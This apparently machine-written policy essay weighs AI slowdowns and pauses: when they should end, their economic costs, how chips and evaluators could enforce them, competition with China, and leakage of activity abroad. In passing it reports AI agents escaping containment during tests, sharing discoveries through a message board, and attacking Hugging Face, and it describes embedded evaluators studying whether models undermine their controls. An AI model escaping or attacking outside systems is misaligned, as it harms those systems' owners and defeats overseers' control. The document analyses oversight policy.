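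A pause should end on evidence about the danger that prompted it. A deployment pause could end when independent testers could no longer get prohibited biological help from the model, and a pause on agent tests could end when the agents stopped escaping. Confirming that agents have stopped escaping takes many trials. If n independent trials produce no escapes, a regulator can be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without an escape, that limit is one in 1,000, which is too high for a company that runs thousands of agents at once, because it could still expect several escapes in each run. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without an escape.

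The trials also have to be independent, but in July the agents shared discoveries through a message board. A thousand agents that can communicate may amount to a single trial, so a regulator should count whole runs rather than agents. It should also include runs in which the testers deliberately disable one barrier, in line with the aviation rule on single failures.

A slowdown meant to limit job loss has no comparable end point, because no test could show that the economy was ready. A government would have to choose an end date or tie the limit to a measure such as the number of displaced workers still looking for a job.

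A pause can also end because outside circumstances change. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them, even if the original danger remained. The law must specify what happens if nobody decides whether to end a pause. A slow agency can turn a few months into years if the pause continues by default, but automatic expiry lets a company wait for the deadline without fixing anything. For recoverable harms, a reasonable compromise is a 90-day pause that the agency can renew only by publishing evidence that the company still fails the test.

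## What a slowdown would cost, and who would pay

The worked example above assumed that a binding rule would cost $3 billion a year and a slowdown $150 billion. The first figure is probably too high for a rule that requires reports, audits and outside evaluators. A slowdown could cost far more than $150 billion, mainly because it would delay the benefits of future models, and nobody knows how large those benefits will be.

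### Slower growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could raise world output by about 7% over ten years. Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated a gain of only about 1% in American output over the same period.

Suppose the gain arrives in ten equal yearly steps and a slowdown postpones each step by a year. With a total gain of 7%, world output would be 0.7% lower in each of the ten years. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the loss would total about $7 trillion. If Acemoglu's 1% applied to the whole world, the loss would total about $1 trillion.

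These figures overstate what a slowdown would cost, because a hospital or an accountant could still use every model already on sale if new models were limited, and both forecasts are mainly about how firms will adopt models like these. Adoption might even speed up under the cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose.

The loss from a delay is greatest for problems that need a better model, such as scientific ones that current models cannot solve. If a quarter of AI's gains came from new models, a one-year delay would cost $1.75 trillion on the Goldman Sachs forecast and $250 billion on Acemoglu's. Suppose the delay also halved the chance of a Covid-scale disaster for a year. By Viscusi's estimate of the worldwide cost of Covid deaths, the delay would break even if the yearly chance of such a disaster were otherwise 1.7% at the lower cost, or 12% at the higher.

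Both forecasts are also old for the field, and future models might do much more. Amodei believes that AI could "greatly accelerate" economic growth, but gives no number. If new models raised world growth from 3% to 5% a year, a one-year delay would leave output nearly 2% lower in every later year for as long as the faster growth lasted. That is about $2 trillion a year, several times the combined expected loss from all the harms in the worked example.

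Anyone who expects growth like that needs to believe in a much greater danger to support a slowdown. They may well believe in one, because AI that could transform the economy could also do more damage. The experts on the 2026 forecasting panel thought a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Weighing the benefits of rapid progress against the harms of slow progress would be inconsistent.

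By Lifland's estimates, the waiting periods now under discussion would delay AI by less than six months, so they would do less than half the harm of a one-year delay.

### Deaths during the delay

Advanced AI might prevent many of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Clinical trials limit how soon AI could save lives, but a treatment that enters trials a year late will usually reach patients a year late.

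The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this cost. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, and he counts only the interests of people who are alive now. In his simplest model, society either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. People have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

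(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets society wait while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the danger at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, society should launch at once. Very slow research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, so the longest delays come in between.

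The paper is mostly about extinction, but Bostrom notes that p₀ can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, so the formula also works for disasters that humanity survives. In the table, research halves the danger every year. The third column uses his figure of 1,400 years. The fourth uses the more modest assumption from earlier, that AI prevents 1% of deaths, which would add about five months to the average life.

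| Danger if society launches now | Expected share of humanity killed | Best delay with a 1,400-year life expectancy | Best delay if AI prevents 1% of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of extinction | 20% | 2.6 years | 9.2 years |
| 20% chance that a tenth of humanity dies | 2% | None | 5.8 years |
| 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies | 0.2% | None | 2.5 years |
| 1% chance of 100,000 deaths | About 0.00001% | None | None |

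People who expect superintelligence to end ageing would therefore not accept a delay to avoid any of the three recoverable disasters, while those who expect modest medical benefits would accept a delay of years to avoid the two largest. Neither group would accept a delay to avoid an epidemic that might kill 100,000 people, which further supports addressing that danger through targeted rules.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people are not yet old. At the real death rate, a 20% chance that a tenth of humanity dies would justify a delay of about a year, even if a successful launch raised life expectancy to 1,400 years.

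It also leaves out property damage, so a $500 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would not count. Bostrom adjusts for quality of life, which could include the effects of severe job loss or an authoritarian government, but he assumes that life is better after a successful launch. If life were instead 10% worse and AI prevented only 1% of deaths, never launching would be the best choice under the model. He also finds that longer waits are best if other medical advances greatly reduce death rates, but he does not estimate how likely those advances are.

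In a more elaborate version of Bostrom's model, safety research goes fastest just after a company has a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to hurry to that point and then pause for months, or at most a few years, before full deployment. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports pausing deployment but counts against slowing development beforehand. In his model, however, the danger from the new system begins at launch, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Hurrying to build a system also brings forward the danger of accidents of that kind.

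Delay would affect some people more than others. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many cannot wait long, so Bostrom finds that the best delay is shorter if society gives extra weight to the worst off. Healthy young people in rich countries can wait more easily. But workers whose jobs AI would replace could benefit from a slower pace, and some of them are poor too.

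In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". He fears that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he turns 65, so his objection carries little weight with people who doubt extinction. They have better reason to question the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Debt and investment

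AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily because they expect demand to keep growing. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all the bonds that companies with good credit ratings will issue. The cloud companies' total exposure, which includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as debt, has passed $4 trillion, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). This is the amount at stake, and the Bank does not expect losses anywhere near that large.

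The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The report warned that if AI companies' share prices fell sharply, lenders could lose money along with shareholders, and problems could spread through the many links between the companies. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has since said that such problems could arise if markets overvalue the returns, profits arrive late, or the public loses trust in AI, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

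A slowdown could delay profits. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% interest to build a data centre for models that arrive a year behind schedule. It still owes $600 million in interest for that year, while its chips lose value. A large company could pay this out of other income, but a specialist data-centre operator might not be able to.

How much a slowdown disrupts these investments depends on its design. If a government only capped research compute, companies could use their existing data centres to serve customers, provided there was enough demand. There may well be enough. The technology analyst Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that the industry needs all the compute it is building because AI agents use so much of it. Projects that are planned but not yet built face the greater threat. A company that cannot use a new data centre to train a larger model may cancel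 it, and chipmakers and construction firms would then lose the business. Shareholders would bear the first losses, followed by the pension funds and insurers that hold the bonds.

Even a small chance of a financial crisis could change the result of the worked example. With all three harms included, the slowdown's benefit was $171.5 billion a year and its cost was $150 billion. If the slowdown also created a 3% chance of a $1 trillion financial loss, its expected cost would rise by $30 billion and exceed the benefit.

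A slowdown would deserve only part of the blame for such a loss, though. The Bank issued its warnings when no slowdown was in force, and if investors have overvalued AI, they will probably lose money eventually anyway. A serious AI accident could also cause the loss of public trust that worries Bailey, so measures that prevent accidents also reduce the financial risk. A sudden halt would carry the most financial risk. If a government instead announced a cap a year ahead and tightened it gradually, companies could adjust their plans before they borrowed more.

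### The cost of compliance

The best-known official estimates of the cost of AI rules come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It estimated that meeting the law's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that a firm with no quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

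A fixed cost like that is a much heavier burden on small firms. It would take between a fifth and a third of a year's revenue from a start-up that brings in €1 million, but less than 0.1% from a company that brings in €1 billion. These figures were forecasts, and the law changed before it passed. They also apply to systems for particular uses, so they are a poor guide to what a rule for frontier models would cost.

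A frontier rule applies to very few companies, and they are rich. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Ten embedded evaluators on that salary would cost a company $4 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for the smallest company above the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws. The $3 billion in the worked example would pay for 7,500 evaluators for a year.

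Waiting is likely to cost companies more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would add 20% to the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. A 90-day delay would cost the company about $25 million in sales, six times the cost of the evaluators. Companies could face such losses under a law that let officials block models, but not under one that only required them to report incidents. A $3 billion estimate is therefore generous for reporting and audits, but it might be too low for a law under which officials often delayed releases.

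### Who would gain power

Critics suspect that AI companies would benefit from their own proposed rules. Karpf, who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, while it is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

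Karpf is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If AI companies' funders match industry salaries, the evaluators will depend on people with a stake in the result. If the salaries are much lower, the evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are meant to watch. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001.

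These are good objections to voluntary oversight, but they support binding rules. Amodei's November outline meets one of them by making evaluation compulsory. A law could deal with the others by having a public agency pay the evaluators from fees charged to the companies, and by barring evaluators from working for a company within a few years of assessing it.

Thompson is much more hostile than Karpf to the philosophy behind pacing, but he also thinks Amodei is sincere. He argues that slower progress would still solve several business problems caused by how fast models improve. One involves the "harness", the software that lets a model act as an agent. Thompson used to think Anthropic and OpenAI would earn high profits because each company's models worked best with its own harness. Microsoft has since built a harness that can switch between different companies' models, which has made him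 less sure. If customers can switch easily, a company has to keep paying for better models to retain them, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would relieve that pressure. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, likewise suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch".

A safety measure with a commercial motive behind it can still be useful, but the motive is a reason to look closely at the details. The revenue thresholds in the state laws largely keep large companies from using rules to burden small ones that cannot afford to comply, which is the usual fear. But the leading companies could still use a rule to protect themselves against one another or against a well-funded newcomer.

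A cap on research compute could widen the leading company's advantage over newcomers. Suppose the leader has a million chips and uses 64% of them for capabilities research, while a newcomer with 100,000 chips and few customers uses 90%. The leader then has 640,000 chips on research and the newcomer 90,000, a ratio of about seven to one. If the law capped research at 15% of each company's compute, they would have 150,000 and 15,000, and the ratio would rise to ten to one. The newcomer would also have 85,000 chips left over and too few customers to use them. Allowing every company the same number of chips for research would narrow the gap, but the leaders would lobby hard against it. A simple compromise would be to exempt companies whose total compute is well below the leaders'.

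### Whether progress would resume

Every estimate so far assumes that a slowdown or pause ends on time. A pause could last longer if wolajacy is right that it would break the momentum of investment. On this account, investors are easily frightened, as in the recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period in which investors stay away and AI advances only through Moore's law, the steady long-run improvement in computer chips.

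Suppose training compute grows fourfold every year during the boom but would double only every two years without it. A 16-fold increase then takes two years with the boom and eight without it. If a one-year pause had a 10% chance of ending the boom for good, the expected delay in reaching that increase would be about 1.6 years instead of one, and the forgone benefits would rise accordingly.

The risk is real, but wolajacy probably exaggerates it. AI companies would still earn money from their customers during a pause on training, and researchers can also improve models by finding better algorithms. Bostrom lists the opposite danger, that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and progress then jumps when it ends. A pause could cause either problem, but hardly both at once, so an opponent should not count both in full.

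Grace, writing on 10 November, thinks there is little risk that a halt to AI development would last an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also questions why anyone would trust present society so much more than future society to make the decision. Her argument is persuasive about a permanent halt but less reassuring about a 20-year one, from which people would lose a great deal even if development eventually resumed.

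Some advocates want a very long halt. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan for a global pause that would "hopefully" last decades, and in some versions supporters would try to make it last indefinitely. A short pause could also become long without anyone planning it. Bostrom describes how people might decide "not today" each time the restart date arrived. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but thinks repeated delay is more likely if a single country or international body controls the timing.

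Someone who wants to prevent recoverable disasters doesn't need a pause that long, and can choose a milder measure that is less likely to become permanent. Under Irving's conditional pause, the company keeps the researchers it needs to start again. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers pacing, in which AI development speeds up when society's security and institutions can cope and slows down when they cannot. Training never stops, so investors can still expect new models. But Leicht warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and investors may be wary of a limit that officials can tighten at any time.

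Pacing could even speed up the spread of AI. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." A business may hesitate to rebuild its work around a model that will be superseded in three months, and it might commit sooner if each model stayed current for a year. But many businesses would be just as likely to wait for the next model, however long it took. A single serious accident could also set adoption back further than a modest slowdown would. Nobody has measured either effect, but if either is large, the forgone benefits are smaller than the estimates above.

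## Whether a slowdown can be enforced

The calculations above assume that companies obey a slowdown. To check compliance, an enforcer has to learn who holds the chips, what they use them for, and what the resulting models can do. This is manageable inside the United States, where only a few companies can train frontier models and their data centres are enormous, but it is much harder across borders.

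Most research on enforcement concerns agreements to prevent superintelligence, where a single hidden project could be fatal. If the aim is only to reduce recoverable disasters, such as epidemics and cyberattacks, regulators can tolerate some cheating, as tax authorities do, provided that the cheating doesn't cause more harm than the rule prevents.

### Finding the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. One part is a global chip registry. Manufacturers would give every advanced AI chip an identifier and report each sale, and later owners would report each transfer. Inspectors could then compare the registry with customs records and the chips they find in data centres.

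Nobody runs a registry of advanced chips yet, but the industry's structure would make one practical. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory, but they would have more difficulty finding the chips that companies have already sold.

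The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips each. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use, but an enforcer couldn't be sure.

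Satellites can find the larger clusters. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tries to hide a data centre might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

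A cluster that escapes detection could still train a large model. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little under ten months. A cluster of 1,000 would take the same time to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in Anthropic's proposed federal law. Developers using hidden clusters of this size are unlikely to overtake the largest companies, but they could produce models strong enough to help an attacker.

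### Checking what the chips do

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, so an enforcer also needs to know who the customers are. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend "know your customer" rules like those for banks. A provider would verify the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of compute, record the project's purpose and report suspicious activity. The rules would not cover companies that own their chips, and a customer could evade them by splitting a job among several providers.

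The US Commerce Department has proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Since November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Neither measure would show officials how much compute an American company uses to make its own models more capable.

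To enforce a limit on capabilities research, regulators would need to audit the company's records, as Larsen and Dean propose. Suppose the law caps capabilities research at 15% of compute. A company that mislabels another 5% as safety research would exceed the cap by a third. If auditors rerun a random 1% of jobs and can recognise a mislabelled one, they have a 95% chance of catching a company that mislabels 300 jobs. But they have only a 1% chance if the company puts all its mislabelled work in one large job, so each job's chance of being selected should be proportional to the compute it used.

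Auditors also need records they can trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster uses its compute, which auditors could compare with the company's account. The method applies only to chips the company has declared.

Hardware could enforce some limits directly. With "offline licensing", a chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops or slows until an authority renews its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that firmware, the software built into a chip, could provide this within a year. But a skilled and well-funded group might be able to disable it. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several years to develop, so it can't enforce a slowdown that starts in 2027.

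### What evaluators can see

Chip records indicate only roughly how dangerous a model is. Learning what it can do requires testing, and the July attack showed why testing just before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes from the attack that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

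Embedded evaluators already work at Anthropic. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

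OpenAI's terms are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations, each studying a particular question. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
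| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Staff conversations | Not specified in the announcement | Free only with pre-approved employees | Not specified in the announcement |
| Main limit on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

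Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can publicly report the refusal.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can disclose what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment and gives its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the results on internal models, which will not be made public.

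*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the tasks of the other two pilots. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this role looks much like contract work.

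Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This matters because employees often discuss a problem before anyone writes a report about it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

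METR's work at Anthropic shows what outside reviewers can learn when they have good access. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). After reading the private version, METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

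A speed limit might depend on this kind of number, and Anthropic's public wording would have made the company look safely below the limit. But METR could only publish its disagreement, because no regulator had to act on it.

### What each method misses

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners and transfers of new chips | Chips sold earlier, and where smuggled chips end up | Not globally |
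| Cloud-provider reporting | Customers who rent large amounts of compute | Developers with their own chips; jobs split among providers | Partly, through US rules aimed at foreign users |
| Audits of compute records | How a company divides its declared compute | Undeclared chips and some mislabelled research | Proposed |
| Embedded evaluators | Dangerous abilities and poor safeguards, including in internal use | Whatever lies outside their access, and companies without evaluators | Yes, voluntarily |

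#### Better algorithms

A compute threshold also covers less over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take about 1,000 in a little over three years, few enough to hide from a satellite. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, and the European Commission can do so without a new vote of the full parliament. But each reduction subjects more companies to the rules and makes enforcement more expensive.

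There is also no agreement on where strict limits should start. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose strict limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Enforcers would struggle to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers that quantity effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so a company still needs a lot of compute to find out which ones are useful. Capping research compute at the largest companies would therefore slow the erosion of thresholds without stopping it.

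#### Open weights

Because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, any test or delay has to come before the developer publishes them.

Open models also limit how long a pause at other companies can prevent misuse. In April 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that gap is typical, a deployment pause at American companies would keep a new ability from attackers for about three to six months. That may be long enough to fix known software flaws, but not to build a vaccine factory.

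#### Internal deployment

Outsiders can observe little about a model that a company uses only internally. Satellite images can show the data centre, but not whether the agents running there are answering customers or designing their successors. Companies can choose to let outsiders inspect these models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

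When a company does not cooperate, its employees are the best source of information. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small group. He suggests rewarding whistleblowers, as an American programme for financial crime does. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. This source may not last, because if AI systems do the research, there will be no employees involved who might report it.

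#### Smuggled chips

Export controls are the main existing limit on who can buy advanced chips, but smugglers get around them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). A registry could show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Offline licensing would be more useful, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out unless its new owner could forge a renewal.

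#### Weak penalties

Detection deters a company only if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay cost a company with $500 million in revenue about $25 million. If that company had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine for ignoring the delay would have to exceed $50 million. A fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation in California's law, would hardly matter. The power to keep the model off the market would be a much stronger deterrent.

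### China and the lead

An American law could bind every company that trains models in the United States, but it could not stop Chinese companies from catching up. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its title with the employees' statement, reports that in September 2026 China's government called the American proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", so Beijing was responding to a warning about China as well as a safety proposal. Its reply does not rule out an agreement, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

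How much a slowdown would matter to the American lead depends on the size of the lead. If American companies progressed at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by six months. That is half of the one-year lead that Trump claims, but all of the three-to-six-month lead that DeepSeek described. Lifland estimates that the waiting periods now under discussion would delay the main milestones by about two to five months. Even that might use up most of the smaller lead.

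China has fewer chips than this comparison suggests. The 1.12 million attributed to it are less than 6% of the world total, although that figure may omit smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The shortage makes it harder for these companies to overtake the leaders, even if the leaders slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. This is plausible for a delay of weeks, but a delay of a year or more would require either a large lead or Chinese cooperation to avoid giving up more.

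A smaller lead also affects some harms more than others. A Chinese company catching up makes an accident with an American company's agents more likely only if the American company then cuts corners to regain its lead. But Carlsmith warns that a slowdown could make the concentration of power worse. Someone who fears concentrated power more than agent accidents should prefer rules on containment to a limit on speed.

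#### China's own controls

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for future open-source exports.

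The draft shows that Beijing is willing to regulate its AI companies. But it restricts what leaves the country and does not limit how fast Chinese models improve. It would also do little to stop the spread of open weights, the form of Chinese AI that an American slowdown is least able to control.

#### Agreements that need less trust

Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He considers common tests before release harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. This order suits people who worry mainly about recoverable disasters, because the easier agreements directly address biological attacks and cyberattacks. Those agreements also require less inspection. Each country can test the other's released models, but checking a speed limit would mean examining chips and research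 records inside a rival's laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China could verify each other's enforcement.

A US–China hotline for AI incidents requires even less trust. If agents escape from a company in one country and damage systems in the other, officials can call to explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliates. The hotline could keep a cyberattack from turning into a war, as in Marcus's power grid scenario, though it would not prevent the escape.

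Wider agreements have so far been weak. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts would be useful if the signatories follow through, but the agreement can't enforce a slowdown.

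### A leakage example

Partial enforcement can be worthwhile, but it can also push activity to places where nobody monitors it. Suppose AI creates 100 units of risk, 80 from companies that a law covers and 20 from everyone else. If the law halves the covered companies' risk, the total falls to 40 + 20 = 60, a cut of 40%.

Now suppose a quarter of the covered activity moves beyond the law's reach, to a foreign company or an open model, and becomes twice as risky because nobody monitors it. The activity that moved used to create 20 units of risk and now creates 40. The covered activity that remains creates 30 units instead of 60, and the companies that were never covered still create 20. Total risk falls from 100 units to 90, a cut of only 10%.

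In general, the cut is

S × [r − x(m − 1 + r)],

where S is the covered share of the risk, r is the proportion by which the law reduces it, x is the share of covered activity that moves, and m is how many times riskier that activity becomes. The table applies the formula to four imagined laws, with S at 80% and m at 2.

| Law | Reduction in covered risk | Activity that moves | Change in total risk |
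|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with good control of chips | 50% | 5% | −34% |
| Slowdown with moderate leakage | 50% | 25% | −10% |
| Slowdown with heavy leakage | 50% | 40% | +8% |
| Containment and reporting rule | 30% | 2% | −22% |

A slowdown becomes useless if a third of the activity it covers moves elsewhere, and harmful if more does. A weaker rule can achieve more if it gives companies little reason to leave. The one-third figure is an assumption, but it is realistic to expect stricter rules to drive more companies away, since a company will go to more trouble to escape a year's delay than to avoid filing reports.

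Leakage also changes the earlier comparison of costs and benefits. With the Covid-scale disaster included, the expected loss was $343 billion a year. Cutting that loss by 40% is worth $137 billion, already less than the slowdown's assumed cost of $150 billion, and cutting it by 10% is worth $34 billion. The containment and reporting rule's 22% cut would be worth about $75 billion. If the estimate excludes the Covid-scale disaster, the rule's cut would be worth $5 billion, more than the $3 billion that a binding rule is assumed to cost.

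The amount of leakage depends on the harm. A slowdown at a few companies would do little to stop bioterrorists, who can switch models in minutes. The outside defences discussed earlier have much less leakage. DNA screening would still have a gap wherever the law doesn't require sellers to screen, but security standards for hospitals and power companies have hardly any leakage.

Agent accidents are easier to control at the source, because thousands of advanced agents need a large data centre, which a company can't quickly move or hide. Containment rules, incident reports and embedded evaluators should therefore remain effective even if China adopts none of them. They will be harder to escape if the law applies to any company that sells in the country, wherever it trains its models, because a company would then have to give up its customers there to avoid the rules.

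A cap on research compute could also work for a while, as long as frontier research needs large clusters and the American lead is longer than the delay. A slowdown of several years would need China's participation and a reliable way to find hidden chips, and neither exists yet.

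## What restraints on earlier technologies did

Governments and scientists have often restrained a technology over harms that humanity would survive. Seven cases can be compared with AI. Three were temporary halts to genetic engineering, virus research and the use of an airliner. The other four restraints, on medicines, ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, had much longer-lasting effects.

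### Pauses that ended

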